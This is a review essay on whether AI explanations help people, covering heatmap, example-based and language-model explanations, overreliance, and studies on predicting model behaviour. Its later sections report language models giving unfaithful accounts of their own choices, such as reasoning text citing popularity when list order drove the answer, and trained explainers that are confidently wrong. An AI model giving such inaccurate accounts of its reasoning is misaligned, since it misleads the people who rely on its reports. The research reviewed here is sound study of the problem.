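In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) studied students solving logic puzzles with an AI system. When the system's answer was right, students were significantly less accurate with misleading explanations than with good ones, yet their confidence did not fall significantly. The effect on accuracy was large, though only 22 students took part. In one puzzle, the system correctly chose "flowers" as the odd word out, but explained that the other words were colours, when the right reason was that they were all names of flowers.

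Cabitza and colleagues call this a halo effect, in which a bad explanation makes people reject good advice. They also suggest that students were satisfied with the explanation and so didn't check the answer. These accounts conflict, because a student who accepted the answer without checking it would have been right. The good and misleading explanations also came with different puzzles, which may not have been equally hard.

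An explanation can also do harm by being right in this sense. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023), 136 people identified birds, first alone and then with an AI system's answer and an explanation. The system was wrong half the time. For about half the participants, the explanation was the three training photos most similar to the one being identified, according to a network's features. The researchers called the explanation correct if all three photos showed the species the system had named, and incorrect if at least two showed some other species.

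Participants who knew less about birds got 49.3 per cent right with correct photos and 36.7 per cent with incorrect ones. When the system was wrong, the photos had the opposite effect on experts. Those who had already identified the bird kept their answer 57 per cent of the time with incorrect photos, but only 29 per cent with correct ones. The correct photos all showed the same wrong species, which probably made the system's mistake look well supported, while a mixed set made it look doubtful.

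The same procedure picked the photos in both cases, so the "incorrect" photos may have been just as faithful to the network. They gave experts a useful hint that the network's features didn't match its answer.

### What people and the network each need to see

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues directly compared what makes sense to people with what matters to a network by giving both the same small pieces of photos. They made some pieces using heatmaps from two methods, Grad-CAM and XRAI, keeping the highest-scoring 5 per cent of each photo and blacking out the rest. They made others from the areas that people had looked at, or had outlined as the most important. Participants said whether a piece matched a label such as "desert", and the network classified the same pieces.

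For some scenes, the same heatmaps worked better for both people and the network. Both did better with XRAI's pieces than with Grad-CAM's for lighthouses and windmills, and better with Grad-CAM's for deserts and wheat fields. But people could often recognise offices and dining rooms from 5 per cent of the photo, while the network's top five labels never included the right one. People had the easier task, because they only had to accept or reject one label, while the network had to choose from 365. Once the pieces covered more than about a quarter of the photo, the network did best on these rooms with XRAI's pieces, although people had found XRAI's small pieces the hardest to recognise.

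More surprisingly, the network did better with the areas people had outlined than with those highlighted by heatmaps of its own workings. For lighthouses and windmills, it had the right label among its five best guesses for 80 per cent of the outlined pieces, 50 per cent of XRAI's and 30 per cent of Grad-CAM's. Since the people drawing the outlines weren't explaining the network, this shows that a piece can be enough for the network to find the right label without being what it relied on in the full photo. An explanation can therefore score well on this kind of test even if it reflects human judgement more than the network's.

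Freiesleben and König object to fitting explanations to human intuition. They argue that an explanation should give people grounds for deciding whether to trust a model, and shouldn't be designed to win their trust. A team that kept whichever heatmap of the wolf classifier looked most sensible would discard the one showing that the classifier relies on snow.

Developers can still adapt an explanation to how people read it, as long as they don't change what it claims about the model. For example, a note telling Baer and colleagues' participants to look for peaks and valleys rather than slopes might have helped more of them and would have been true of the simulated system.

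### Short explanations leave things out

Freiesleben and König point out that developers can make models as complex as they like, but people need simple explanations, so no single explanation can be faithful to every aspect of a complex model.

Suppose a network usually outputs "wolf" when there is snow, but has dozens of exceptions. Someone who knows only that rule might correctly predict the network's label for 90 of 100 images, and a two-page list of exceptions might raise that to 99. An engineer deciding whether to use the network in summer needs only the rule, but an auditor who suspects that the network treats black dogs differently needs the list. A printout of all the network's numerical settings would be complete, but it would help neither of them.

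People can also mislead by choosing what an explanation omits. According to Freiesleben and König, someone can manipulate a counterfactual for a single case without changing much of the model's overall behaviour, and a broad summary can hide a problem that affects only a few cases. They recommend using several methods that describe different aspects of a model, and they reject the claim that such methods can be "wrong", because each describes its own aspect correctly.

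Accuracy is a better defense of an explanation method than of its use. A saliency map may correctly show how sensitive an image classifier's score for "wolf" is to each pixel, but few viewers want to know that. If they take the map as the reason for the label, they can draw a false conclusion even though the map was calculated correctly.

Common faithfulness scores don't separate these qualities well either. Baer and colleagues note that scores based on altering parts of the input measure a mix of correctness, completeness and compactness. An explanation method can therefore score higher without describing the model more accurately.

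### What faithfulness is needed for

When people need to understand the model's behaviour, a faithful explanation is not enough. More than half of the people with perfect highlights failed to reach 80 per cent, and in Kim and colleagues' study, people struggled to identify BagNet's choice of bird from heatmaps that showed its actual scores. Perfect faithfulness doesn't seem to be necessary either, since some people predicted well at 85 per cent overlap. Some faithfulness is necessary, but the amount must depend on the task. For example, if someone shifted a highlight by a third of its width, it would still show snow in a large field of snow, but it would miss a leaf vein entirely.

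When the thing to be explained is a fact about the world, such as whether an animal is a wolf, faithfulness to the model is neither necessary nor sufficient to help people. The routes in the maze experiments helped people although no model had produced them, and a faithful account of the snow classifier doesn't identify the animal. The wrong explanations of buildings suggest that the information an explanation gives about the task matters more than its faithfulness. Morrison and colleagues' results with experts show that even an explanation that fits the answer can mislead when the answer is wrong.

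An engineer trying to correct an error in the model most needs a faithful explanation, because an unfaithful one could lead them to fix something the model doesn't use. Baer and colleagues' experiment can't test this because their simulated system always gave the right label for the right reason, so a correct highlight was true of both the system and the task. They propose varying separately whether a highlight is true of the system and whether it is true of the task, to find out whether people notice flawed reasoning when an explanation shows it accurately.

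## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

A shepherd who sees the label "wolf" has to decide whether to bring the sheep in. Experiments on decisions like this one compare how often people decide correctly with an AI system's advice alone and with the advice plus an explanation. On average, the explanations have improved accuracy very little.

### The average across experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They found 74 papers, which reported 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. Each effect size is a single comparison, so an experiment with several conditions or measures yields several. Of the 370 effect sizes, 142 (38 per cent) involved explanations. Guo and colleagues mistakenly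 cite the work as a meta-analysis of 370 studies, roughly half of which provided explanations.

Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. People with an AI system did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). The table splits these results by whether people saw an explanation, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

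| | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|---|
| With an explanation | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) |
| Without an explanation | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) |

The two rows are almost the same. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to put less effort into explanations and more into how people and AI systems divide the work. That advice goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Most of this comparison is between experiments with different tasks and participants, so it can't isolate the effect of an explanation within one task. The effect sizes also varied greatly, and an average near zero could hide explanations that help in some tasks and do harm in others. Vaccaro and colleagues say they had too few studies to look for such combinations of explanation and task.

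Whether the person or the AI system did better alone was a much better predictor of how the pair performed. The pair outperformed both when the person was better alone (g = 0.46), but did worse than the system when the system was better alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. The AI system was right 73 per cent of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55 per cent for people and 69 per cent for the two together. It was also right 73 per cent of the time when identifying birds, but people were right 81 per cent of the time and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the system, which fits Chen and colleagues' argument that spotting a model's errors takes knowledge of the task.

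Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked small samples of the agents' work. By October 2026 the analysis covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35), although only 171 effect sizes allowed the second comparison.

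This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues call the result exploratory, because they tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. What counts as an explanation may also have changed. A chatbot's explanation can contain facts about the task that the person didn't know, whereas a heatmap only highlights parts of what they can already see.

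### Fake hotel reviews

Experiments that vary the explanation within one task help show what it adds. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to tell genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fake ones that paid writers had invented. People are known to be bad at this. A simple model that added up weights for the words in a review classified 87 per cent of 320 test reviews correctly.

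Each participant judged 20 of these reviews, and 80 people took part in each condition. Some saw only the review. Others also saw the model's label, alone or with an explanation. The explanation was either a heatmap over the ten most influential words or the two most similar training reviews, one genuine and one fake. Another group saw the label and a statement that the model was about 87 per cent accurate.

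| What people saw besides the review | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's label | 61.9% |
| The label and similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The label and a heatmap | 72.5% |
| The label and the model's accuracy | 74.6% |

Adding the heatmap to the label raised people's scores by more than 10 percentage points, but this doesn't show that it helped them understand the model. Someone who accepted every label would have scored 87 per cent, so anything that made people agree with the model more often would have raised their scores.

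Lai and Tan tested this by showing another group heatmaps that highlighted words at random. This group accepted 73.4 per cent of the model's labels, significantly more than people who saw the label alone but less than the 78.7 per cent accepted by people with real heatmaps. The real heatmaps therefore had some extra effect, but much of the increase came simply from having words highlighted.

The published figures also show how little people with real heatmaps gained from choosing which labels to accept. Suppose someone accepted 78.7 per cent of the labels completely at random and reversed the rest. They would be right whenever they accepted a correct label or reversed a wrong one:

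0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 ≈ 0.712

That is 71.2 per cent, and the real participants scored 72.5. How often they agreed with the model can account for nearly all of their accuracy, and noticing its mistakes for hardly any.

People who saw a heatmap without the label did only slightly better than people who saw the review alone. Lai and Tan think even this gain may have come from the three practice reviews. One participant noticed many highlighted uses of "my" in a fake practice review and looked for the same pattern afterwards.

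### Beer, books and law school questions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Where explanations had improved people's decisions, the AI system was almost always more accurate alone than people were with its help, as in Lai and Tan's study. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally good, so that people would not do well by always accepting or always ignoring the system's advice.

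In two of the tasks, people decided whether beer or book reviews were mostly positive or negative. The researchers picked 50 reviews for each task so that the system was right 84 per cent of the time. The third task used 20 logic questions like those in American law school admission tests. The system got 65 per cent of these right, and people in a pilot study got 67 per cent. About 100 people took part in each condition. In the review tasks, they earned extra money only if they scored above 90 per cent, which they couldn't do by copying the system.

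Everyone who had the system's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation of that answer, either highlighted words in a review or a short written argument on a logic question. Others saw explanations of the system's two most likely answers.

On all three tasks, people who saw the system's answer and its confidence did better than either the system or people working alone. The hotel study found no such complementary performance. On beer reviews, these people were right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the system and 82 per cent for people alone. Adding explanations didn't improve their accuracy. People who also saw the highlighted words were right 88 per cent of the time, and no kind of explanation was significantly better on any task than showing just the answer and confidence. Even highlights that one of the researchers had chosen by hand made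 no significant difference.

### Why one study found a gain and the other didn't

Guo and colleagues reanalysed both studies with their measure of behavioural value, which here is the change in accuracy. For hotel reviews, accuracy rose by 10 percentage points with heatmaps, 8 with similar reviews and 7 with random highlights. The four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by 0 to 1 point for book reviews and by −2 to 0 points for beer reviews.

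They attribute the contrast to what people could already do. People who saw only the model's label for a hotel review had captured about a fifth of the improvement that an ideal reasoner could get from the text, which left much to gain. But most people can tell whether a beer review is favourable, and the explanations contained almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. Guo and colleagues argue that researchers could have predicted that explanations wouldn't help if they had measured this beforehand.

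This accounts for why there was room to improve on the hotel reviews, but not for how people improved. Randomly highlighted words contain no information about whether a review is fake, yet they produced 7 of the 10 points. A simpler calculation covers that result too. Suppose a person is right with probability h and the system with probability a, and something leads the person to drop their own answer for the system's on a few more cases, chosen at random. On each of those cases, the chance of being right changes by

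a − h.

The AI is more accurate than people on their own by 36 percentage points for hotel reviews (0.87 − 0.51) and by 2 points for beer reviews (0.84 − 0.82). If an explanation made people switch to the AI's answer in an extra fifth of cases, their accuracy would rise by about 7 points on hotels and less than half a point on beer. The same increase in agreement could therefore look like a large benefit in one study and no benefit in the other, even if the explanation didn't improve anyone's understanding.

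### How an explanation makes wrong advice more convincing

Explanations can affect people's decisions even when their average effect on accuracy is zero. Bansal and colleagues looked separately at the cases the system got right and wrong. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the system's answer raised people's accuracy when the answer was right and lowered it when the answer was wrong. The gains and the losses from extra overreliance roughly cancelled out.

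Highlighting the words that led to an answer shows only the evidence for that answer. In one of the book reviews, the reviewer praised the book at the start but criticised it at the end, and the system wrongly labelled the review positive. A reader who saw only the opening highlighted could easily stop reading there and miss the criticism.

Book reviews were an exception, since explanations raised accuracy on them by about 5 points when the system was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the system's mistakes on these reviews obvious and learned to rely on it less.

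### Skin images

A larger study compared how explanations affect people with and without medical training (Xu, Hu and colleagues, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, 2025 preprint). *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 (Columbia DBMI, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*). Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same main accuracy figures for the published version as the preprint does.

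In the first experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether each of 12 skin photos showed melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. A model's predictions were right for ten of the photos and wrong for two. Participants saw the prediction and the model's confidence either alone or with a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images that had the same label, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. Everyone judged each photo both with and without the AI system's help.

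The system's help raised average accuracy from 69.7 to 75.8 per cent. The table shows the change in percentage points for each form of help.

| Form of help | All photos | When the prediction was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With an explanation in words | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

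Each kind of explanation increased both the gains and the losses, and the explanation in words increased them most. The overall differences between the four forms weren't significant. But people's accuracy depended significantly more on whether the model was right when they saw the explanation in words than when they saw only the prediction.

Whether the explanation helps overall depends on how accurate the model is. Compared with the bare prediction, the explanation in words added 4.8 points when the model was right and took away a further 6.5 when it was wrong. If those figures held at other levels of accuracy, the explanation would help overall only with a model that was right more than about 58 per cent of the time (6.5 / 11.3). The model in the study was right 83 per cent of the time. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, similarly says in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance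 vary based on user expertise* that wrong advice hurt people more than right advice helped them, and that they did better overall because the model was very good. The 58 per cent figure also gives all mistakes equal weight, although missing a melanoma is far worse than worrying about a mole.

GPT-4V wrote reasons for labels that another model had chosen, so its explanations were justifications in Freiesleben and König's sense. When a label was wrong, GPT-4V had to justify a mistake. In one case, a harmless but unusual mole was wrongly labelled "melanoma", and GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves didn't match. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but a person without training couldn't judge how much it counted here. Xu and colleagues say that the explanations rarely described things that weren't in the photo but often relied on signs that were only partly present. They add that their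 instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming the condition in each of 12 photos, with up to three guesses. The model was right about 79 per cent of the time. Without the model, the doctors put the right condition first 11.5 per cent of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the explanation in words by 17.7, but the difference between these gains wasn't significant. When the model was wrong, its advice barely changed the doctors' accuracy.

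Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the doctors from bad advice. It probably did to some extent, since 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the model more. But the doctors were right only 11.5 per cent of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall and the experiment could hardly have detected much harm. With the explanations in words, doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better than when they worked alone (a correlation of 0.49 rather than 0.08), which could help them decide when to ask a specialist.

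### Making people decide first, and other remedies

If an explanation persuades people before they have thought about a case, one remedy is to have them commit to an answer before they see the AI system's answer. Xu and colleagues tested this in both experiments. Half of the participants judged each photo on their own, then saw the model's advice and could change their minds. The other half saw the advice from the start, then reconsidered the photo with the advice hidden.

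Whether participants saw the AI's advice before or after making their own decision made no significant difference to final accuracy, either among the public or among doctors. Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians decide first, mainly because more participants were "deferential" when they saw the advice first. The deferential share rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points among the public, but this wasn't significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences between people. The largest increase, 19 points, was among doctors who saw explanations in words.

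Xu and colleagues' measure of deference is a problem, though. It counted participants as deferential if they got wrong every case that the model got wrong, and each person saw only two or three such cases. A doctor with an 11.5 per cent chance of naming each condition would miss all of them about three times in four without looking at the advice. The same problem affects the study's finding that deferential people had been less accurate to begin with, because less skilled people are more likely to miss those cases whether or not they follow the model. So deciding first seems to do no harm, but this study gives little reason to think it helps much.

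Another remedy is to show evidence against the system's answer as well as for it. In Bansal and colleagues' pilot study with beer reviews, highlighting the evidence for both labels reduced overreliance, but it also made people less accurate when the system was right. They then tried an adaptive version, which highlighted evidence for both labels only when the system's confidence was below a threshold, set at about 89 per cent for the reviews. Half of the reviews fell below it, including seven of the eight that the system got wrong.

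People did agree with the system less often on that half, as the researchers had intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. A likely reason is that even among the 25 reviews where the system was least sure, it got 18 right. Someone who just became more suspicious of all 25 would reject more good advice than bad. To benefit, people had to pick out the seven mistakes, and the two sets of highlighted words may not have helped them do that.

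Lai and Tan found that telling people how accurate a system is can backfire. They gave some participants a false figure for the model's accuracy. Even people who read that it was right about 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, accepted more of its labels than people who read nothing about its accuracy. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers added that this meant "5 out of 10 times". Apparently, an accuracy figure can make people trust a system more, as random highlights can, unless they understand what the figure means.

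The remedies for overreliance that have better evidence change the work a person has to do. Vasconcelos and colleagues reduced overreliance on large mazes by making answers easier to check, and de Jong and colleagues reduced it in their experiments by leaving out part of the explanation.

### Professionals and their own tasks

The hotel heatmaps seem to have helped mostly by making people agree with a model that was more accurate than they were. Explanations have also helped professionals who could check them against their own knowledge. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed magnified images of melanomas and harmless moles with two AI systems, one of which explained its predictions in dermatological terms. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to catching melanomas and recognising harmless moles, was 79.9 per cent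 with the system that gave no explanations and 82.7 per cent with the one that did.

The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.013) but small, about half an image in the set of 16 that the dermatologists judged. Of the dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The task was close to their real work, but they judged stored images rather than examining patients.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, an earlier study with a system of this kind, found that the system's explanations closely matched those dermatologists give. That may be why they were useful. Dermatologists learn to look for signs such as an irregular border, so when a system cites one, they can check the image for it and judge how much it matters. The sonographers who estimated the age of fetuses lacked this advantage because they normally work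 from measurements. The public could also look for an irregular border, but didn't know how much weight to give it.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which physical therapists looked at an analysis of each patient and gave an AI system feedback on particular features. The system used this feedback in its assessments, which were right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the therapists alone and 87 per cent for the system without their feedback. The therapists could correct what the system had got wrong about a patient and leave the final calculation to it, rather than having to accept or reject its answer.

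## Do explanations written by language models help people predict them?

In the skin study, GPT-4V wrote reasons for labels that another model had chosen, but a language model can also explain its own answers. The reader may want to know whether the answer is right, or how the model would respond to a slightly different question. A convincing argument for the answer may not help them predict that response.

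### What the words are supposed to explain

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares written explanations from three sources. In one example, a model reads an encyclopedia passage and names Arthur Woolf as the person who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805. When the researchers then asked for a reason, the model wrote that, according to the text, Woolf patented the engine that year. A reason like this could explain why the answer is right or why the model gave it, and the wording seldom shows which.

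Reasoning text, also called chain of thought, comes before the answer and is presented as a record of the steps that led to it. Here the model wrote that the passage dates Woolf's patent to 1805, not 1804.

A written explanation can also be based on a heatmap. The researchers altered parts of the passage to find which ones most affected the answer, then used a template or a second language model to put the result into a sentence, such as "The model mainly relies on the sentence…". The sentence is meant to explain the same thing as the heatmap.

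A language model's explanation can sound plausible and still lead readers to predict its behaviour wrongly. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning text gave the show's popularity as the reason. But the show was first in the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. A reader who believed the explanation would have expected the model to keep picking the show.

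A model can even give the right answer after writing invalid reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes models that learned school mathematics from examples in which the researchers had swapped the reasoning between unrelated problems. The models still solved 82 per cent of problems like those in their training, although none of the reasoning they wrote was valid from start to finish. A right answer is therefore no evidence that the text before it explains the answer. According to the paper, the models may still have done useful reasoning internally.

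### Predicting the answer to a changed question

A language model's explanation of one answer might help someone predict its other answers, which researchers can test by counterfactual simulation. Suppose a model reads about a 45-year-old man with chest pain and answers that he doesn't have heart disease. A predictor, which may be a person or a second model, sees this answer and guesses that the model will also answer "no disease" for a 65-year-old man with the same symptoms. The predictor then reads the model's explanation, which stresses the first man's age, and changes its guess to "disease". If the model does answer "disease" for the older man, the explanation has corrected the prediction.

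Over many such pairs, the gain is the predictor's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations by GPT-5.2 raised predictors' accuracy from 72.5 to 82.05 per cent. This is a normalised gain of 9.55 / 27.5, or about 35 per cent, so predictors made about a third fewer errors with the explanations.

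Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Most of the questions asked for a yes-or-no judgement about a person, such as whether a patient has diabetes or an employee will soon resign. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used general-knowledge questions with yes-or-no answers, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, by the same researchers, used 1,204 pairs of questions about encyclopedia passages.

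To study more natural behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had another model look for unexpected responses and edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, a model explained a line of code that adds 2 to a random whole number from 0 to 9. It said the result is between 2 and 9, but the result can be as high as 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the code's two settings from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The predictor saw the whole conversation and a proposed edit, and judged whether the edit would change the behaviour.

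| Study | Explanation | Predictor | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Roth | Reasoning text or a reason given afterwards | Weaker language model | +30 to +32 |
| | The same | Stronger language model | +15 to +16 |
| | The same, from GPT-4 only | 28 people | +2 |
| Mayne and colleagues | The model's explanation in its reply | Five language models | +4 to +11 |
| *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* | Reasoning text | GPT-5-mini | +18 to +24 |
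| | Reason given afterwards | GPT-5-mini | +3 to +4 |
| | Most influential sentence, quoted in a template | GPT-5-mini | +10 to +17 |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Answer to "why did you do that?" | Five language models | No gain |
| | The same, after training to explain | Five language models | Weaker ones gained, stronger ones lost |

### Easy and hard questions about a model

Part of the disagreement comes from how the changed question is chosen. In Mayne and colleagues' tests, the second question described another real case that differed from the first in at most two features. A patient's record has only about ten features, so an explanation that mentions four or five will often cover the one that changes. When the researchers let more features differ, the normalised gain shrank.

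A long conversation has many more possible causes for a model's behaviour, and the model's explanation may not mention the one that an edit removes. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this difference in tasks explains why they found no gain. Their selection of unexpected behaviour probably matters too, because a plausible reason is a better guide to what a model will do when the model behaves plausibly.

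The normalised gain also varied within Mayne and colleagues' study, from 43 per cent for diabetes to 6 per cent for moral dilemmas about a self-driving car. In one dilemma, the car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, though a reader relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue again.

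Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Some of those predictors may also have been wrong before reading the explanation, so the figure is better treated as an upper limit on how often explanations misled all five.

A changed question can also differ too much from the original for the explanation to help predict the answer. Mayne and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a model explained that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. The next question was whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Predicting the model's answer requires knowing what weight it would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include.

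Hong and Roth compared seven ways of changing a question. Some replaced a word, for example changing "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" to "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" Others changed a quantity, such as "all birds" to "some birds". Explanations usually helped the weaker judge most when a word had changed, while changes of quantity were among those where explanations helped the stronger judge most. A ranking of explanations based on one set of questions and one judge may therefore not hold for another.

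### Stronger predictors gain less

In all three studies that compared predictors of different strength, the stronger ones benefited less from explanations. Hong and Roth's stronger judge gained about half as much as the weaker one. In Mayne and colleagues' study, three smaller predictors gained 11 to 12 points, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash gained about 5. These two had less room to improve, since they were already right 78 to 79 per cent of the time without explanations. That only partly explains the difference, because they also gained less than a quarter of the improvement available to them, while the smaller predictors gained about a third.

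Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to explain their own behaviour, using reports on tens of thousands of cases in which prompt edits had revealed probable causes. The models learned to name specific causes and describe the edits that would confirm them. Weaker predictors did better with these explanations than with the conversation alone, but stronger ones did worse, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

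Another of their tests shows that such training can teach a model to give a new kind of explanation without teaching it when that explanation is true. After a user gave an opinion on whether the writer of a story had behaved badly, Qwen3-8B gave its own verdict and was asked to explain it. Before training, its explanations almost never mentioned the user's opinion. After training, they attributed the verdict to that opinion in 84 per cent of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and in 82 per cent of the cases where it had not.

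A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, learned more. Its explanations cited the user's opinion as a cause in 61 per cent of the cases where the opinion mattered and 31 per cent of those where it didn't. Its explanations of unexpected behaviour still misled the strongest predictors.

### Does the explanation have to come from the model itself?

An explanation might help a predictor by revealing something about the model, or only by supplying facts about the task. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer (for example, Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5). The normalised gain fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points, from 30–36 per cent to 28–33 per cent, so another model's explanation provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

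The remaining tenth can matter in a particular case. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed that the employee had joined recently, while Claude's cited a combination of low pay, a junior position, age and education. The two models disagreed about a second employee, who had more education and longer service. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer about this employee when given that model's own explanation, and all five were wrong when given the other model's.

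Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues also looked for such knowledge but found none. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with the same amount of data, to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Both results can be right, because writing a free explanation is a different task from answering yes or no about an edit, but together they suggest that any advantage from self-knowledge is small.

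*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* also found that one model's explanations help a judge predict other models. Reasoning text from Llama 3 raised the judge's accuracy in predicting the other two models by an average of 18 points, compared with about 20 points for those models' own reasoning text.

In that study, the explanations may have helped mainly by giving the judge information about the passage. The judge's instructions contained both questions and the model's first answer, but not the passage. One of the questions asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the judge predicted that the model would answer 1890. With the reasoning text, which mentioned that the passage describes only an Office of Western Medicine, the judge correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. Any reader who had seen the passage could have worked this out.

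A comparison with random sentences supports this suspicion in part. With Llama 3 as the judge, quoting a random sentence from the passage as the supposed reason raised accuracy by 4.5 points, while quoting the sentence picked by the heatmap method raised it by 16.9, so the choice of sentence clearly mattered for this judge. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the gain from the picked sentence was only 3.9 points, while reasoning text still raised accuracy by 17.9.

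Explanations can also help by correcting a predictor's bias. Mayne and colleagues' predictors too often predicted that a model would change its answer. When the answer had stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8 per cent of the time without the explanation and 20.4 per cent with it. If about two-thirds of the answers stayed the same, this correction would account for Qwen3-32B's entire gain of 11.9 points (0.65 × 18.4 ≈ 12). A note saying that models usually keep their answers might have had much the same effect.

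That can't be the general reason, because the judges in Hong and Roth's study had the opposite habit of assuming that the model would repeat its first answer. Explanations usually made them less likely to assume this, especially when the first answer was wrong.

### Reasoning text or a reason given afterwards?

The studies also differ on whether reasoning text or reasons given afterwards help predictors more. Hong and Roth found almost no difference between the two. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found a large advantage for reasoning text. Mayne and colleagues found that Qwen 3 models' explanations in the reply helped predictors more than their reasoning text did.

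One cause may be that "reasoning text" covers very different things. The models in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* wrote about 30 to 35 words, because the researchers had told them to cite the passage concisely. The Qwen 3 models' reasoning text averaged 722 words, compared with 135 for the explanations in their replies. Mayne and colleagues suspect that predictors had trouble finding the relevant part of the reasoning text. People also had trouble with long reasoning text in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026). Participants looking for errors complained that it was repetitive and had no summary, and they struggled to connect premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself.

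Fluency doesn't seem to help either. When a language model put the heatmap's findings into a more natural sentence, the gain was only about 2 points, far less than from the template that quoted the passage. The model's version often left out part of the original sentence. Naming only the most influential word, such as "Arthur", didn't help.

### People gained less than model judges

Only one of these prediction studies, Hong and Roth's, included people. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to changed questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. A difference this small could be chance, and practice could also explain it, because everyone saw the explanations second. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations improve predictions by both people and model judges, but their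 results give little support to the claim about people.

The volunteers' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, far more than their accuracy did. Their comments show how an explanation could help or mislead them. One learned from an explanation that certain American school programmes give free or cheaper lunches only to eligible pupils, and used this to predict the answer to a related question. Another read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, inferred that the model would call police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction.

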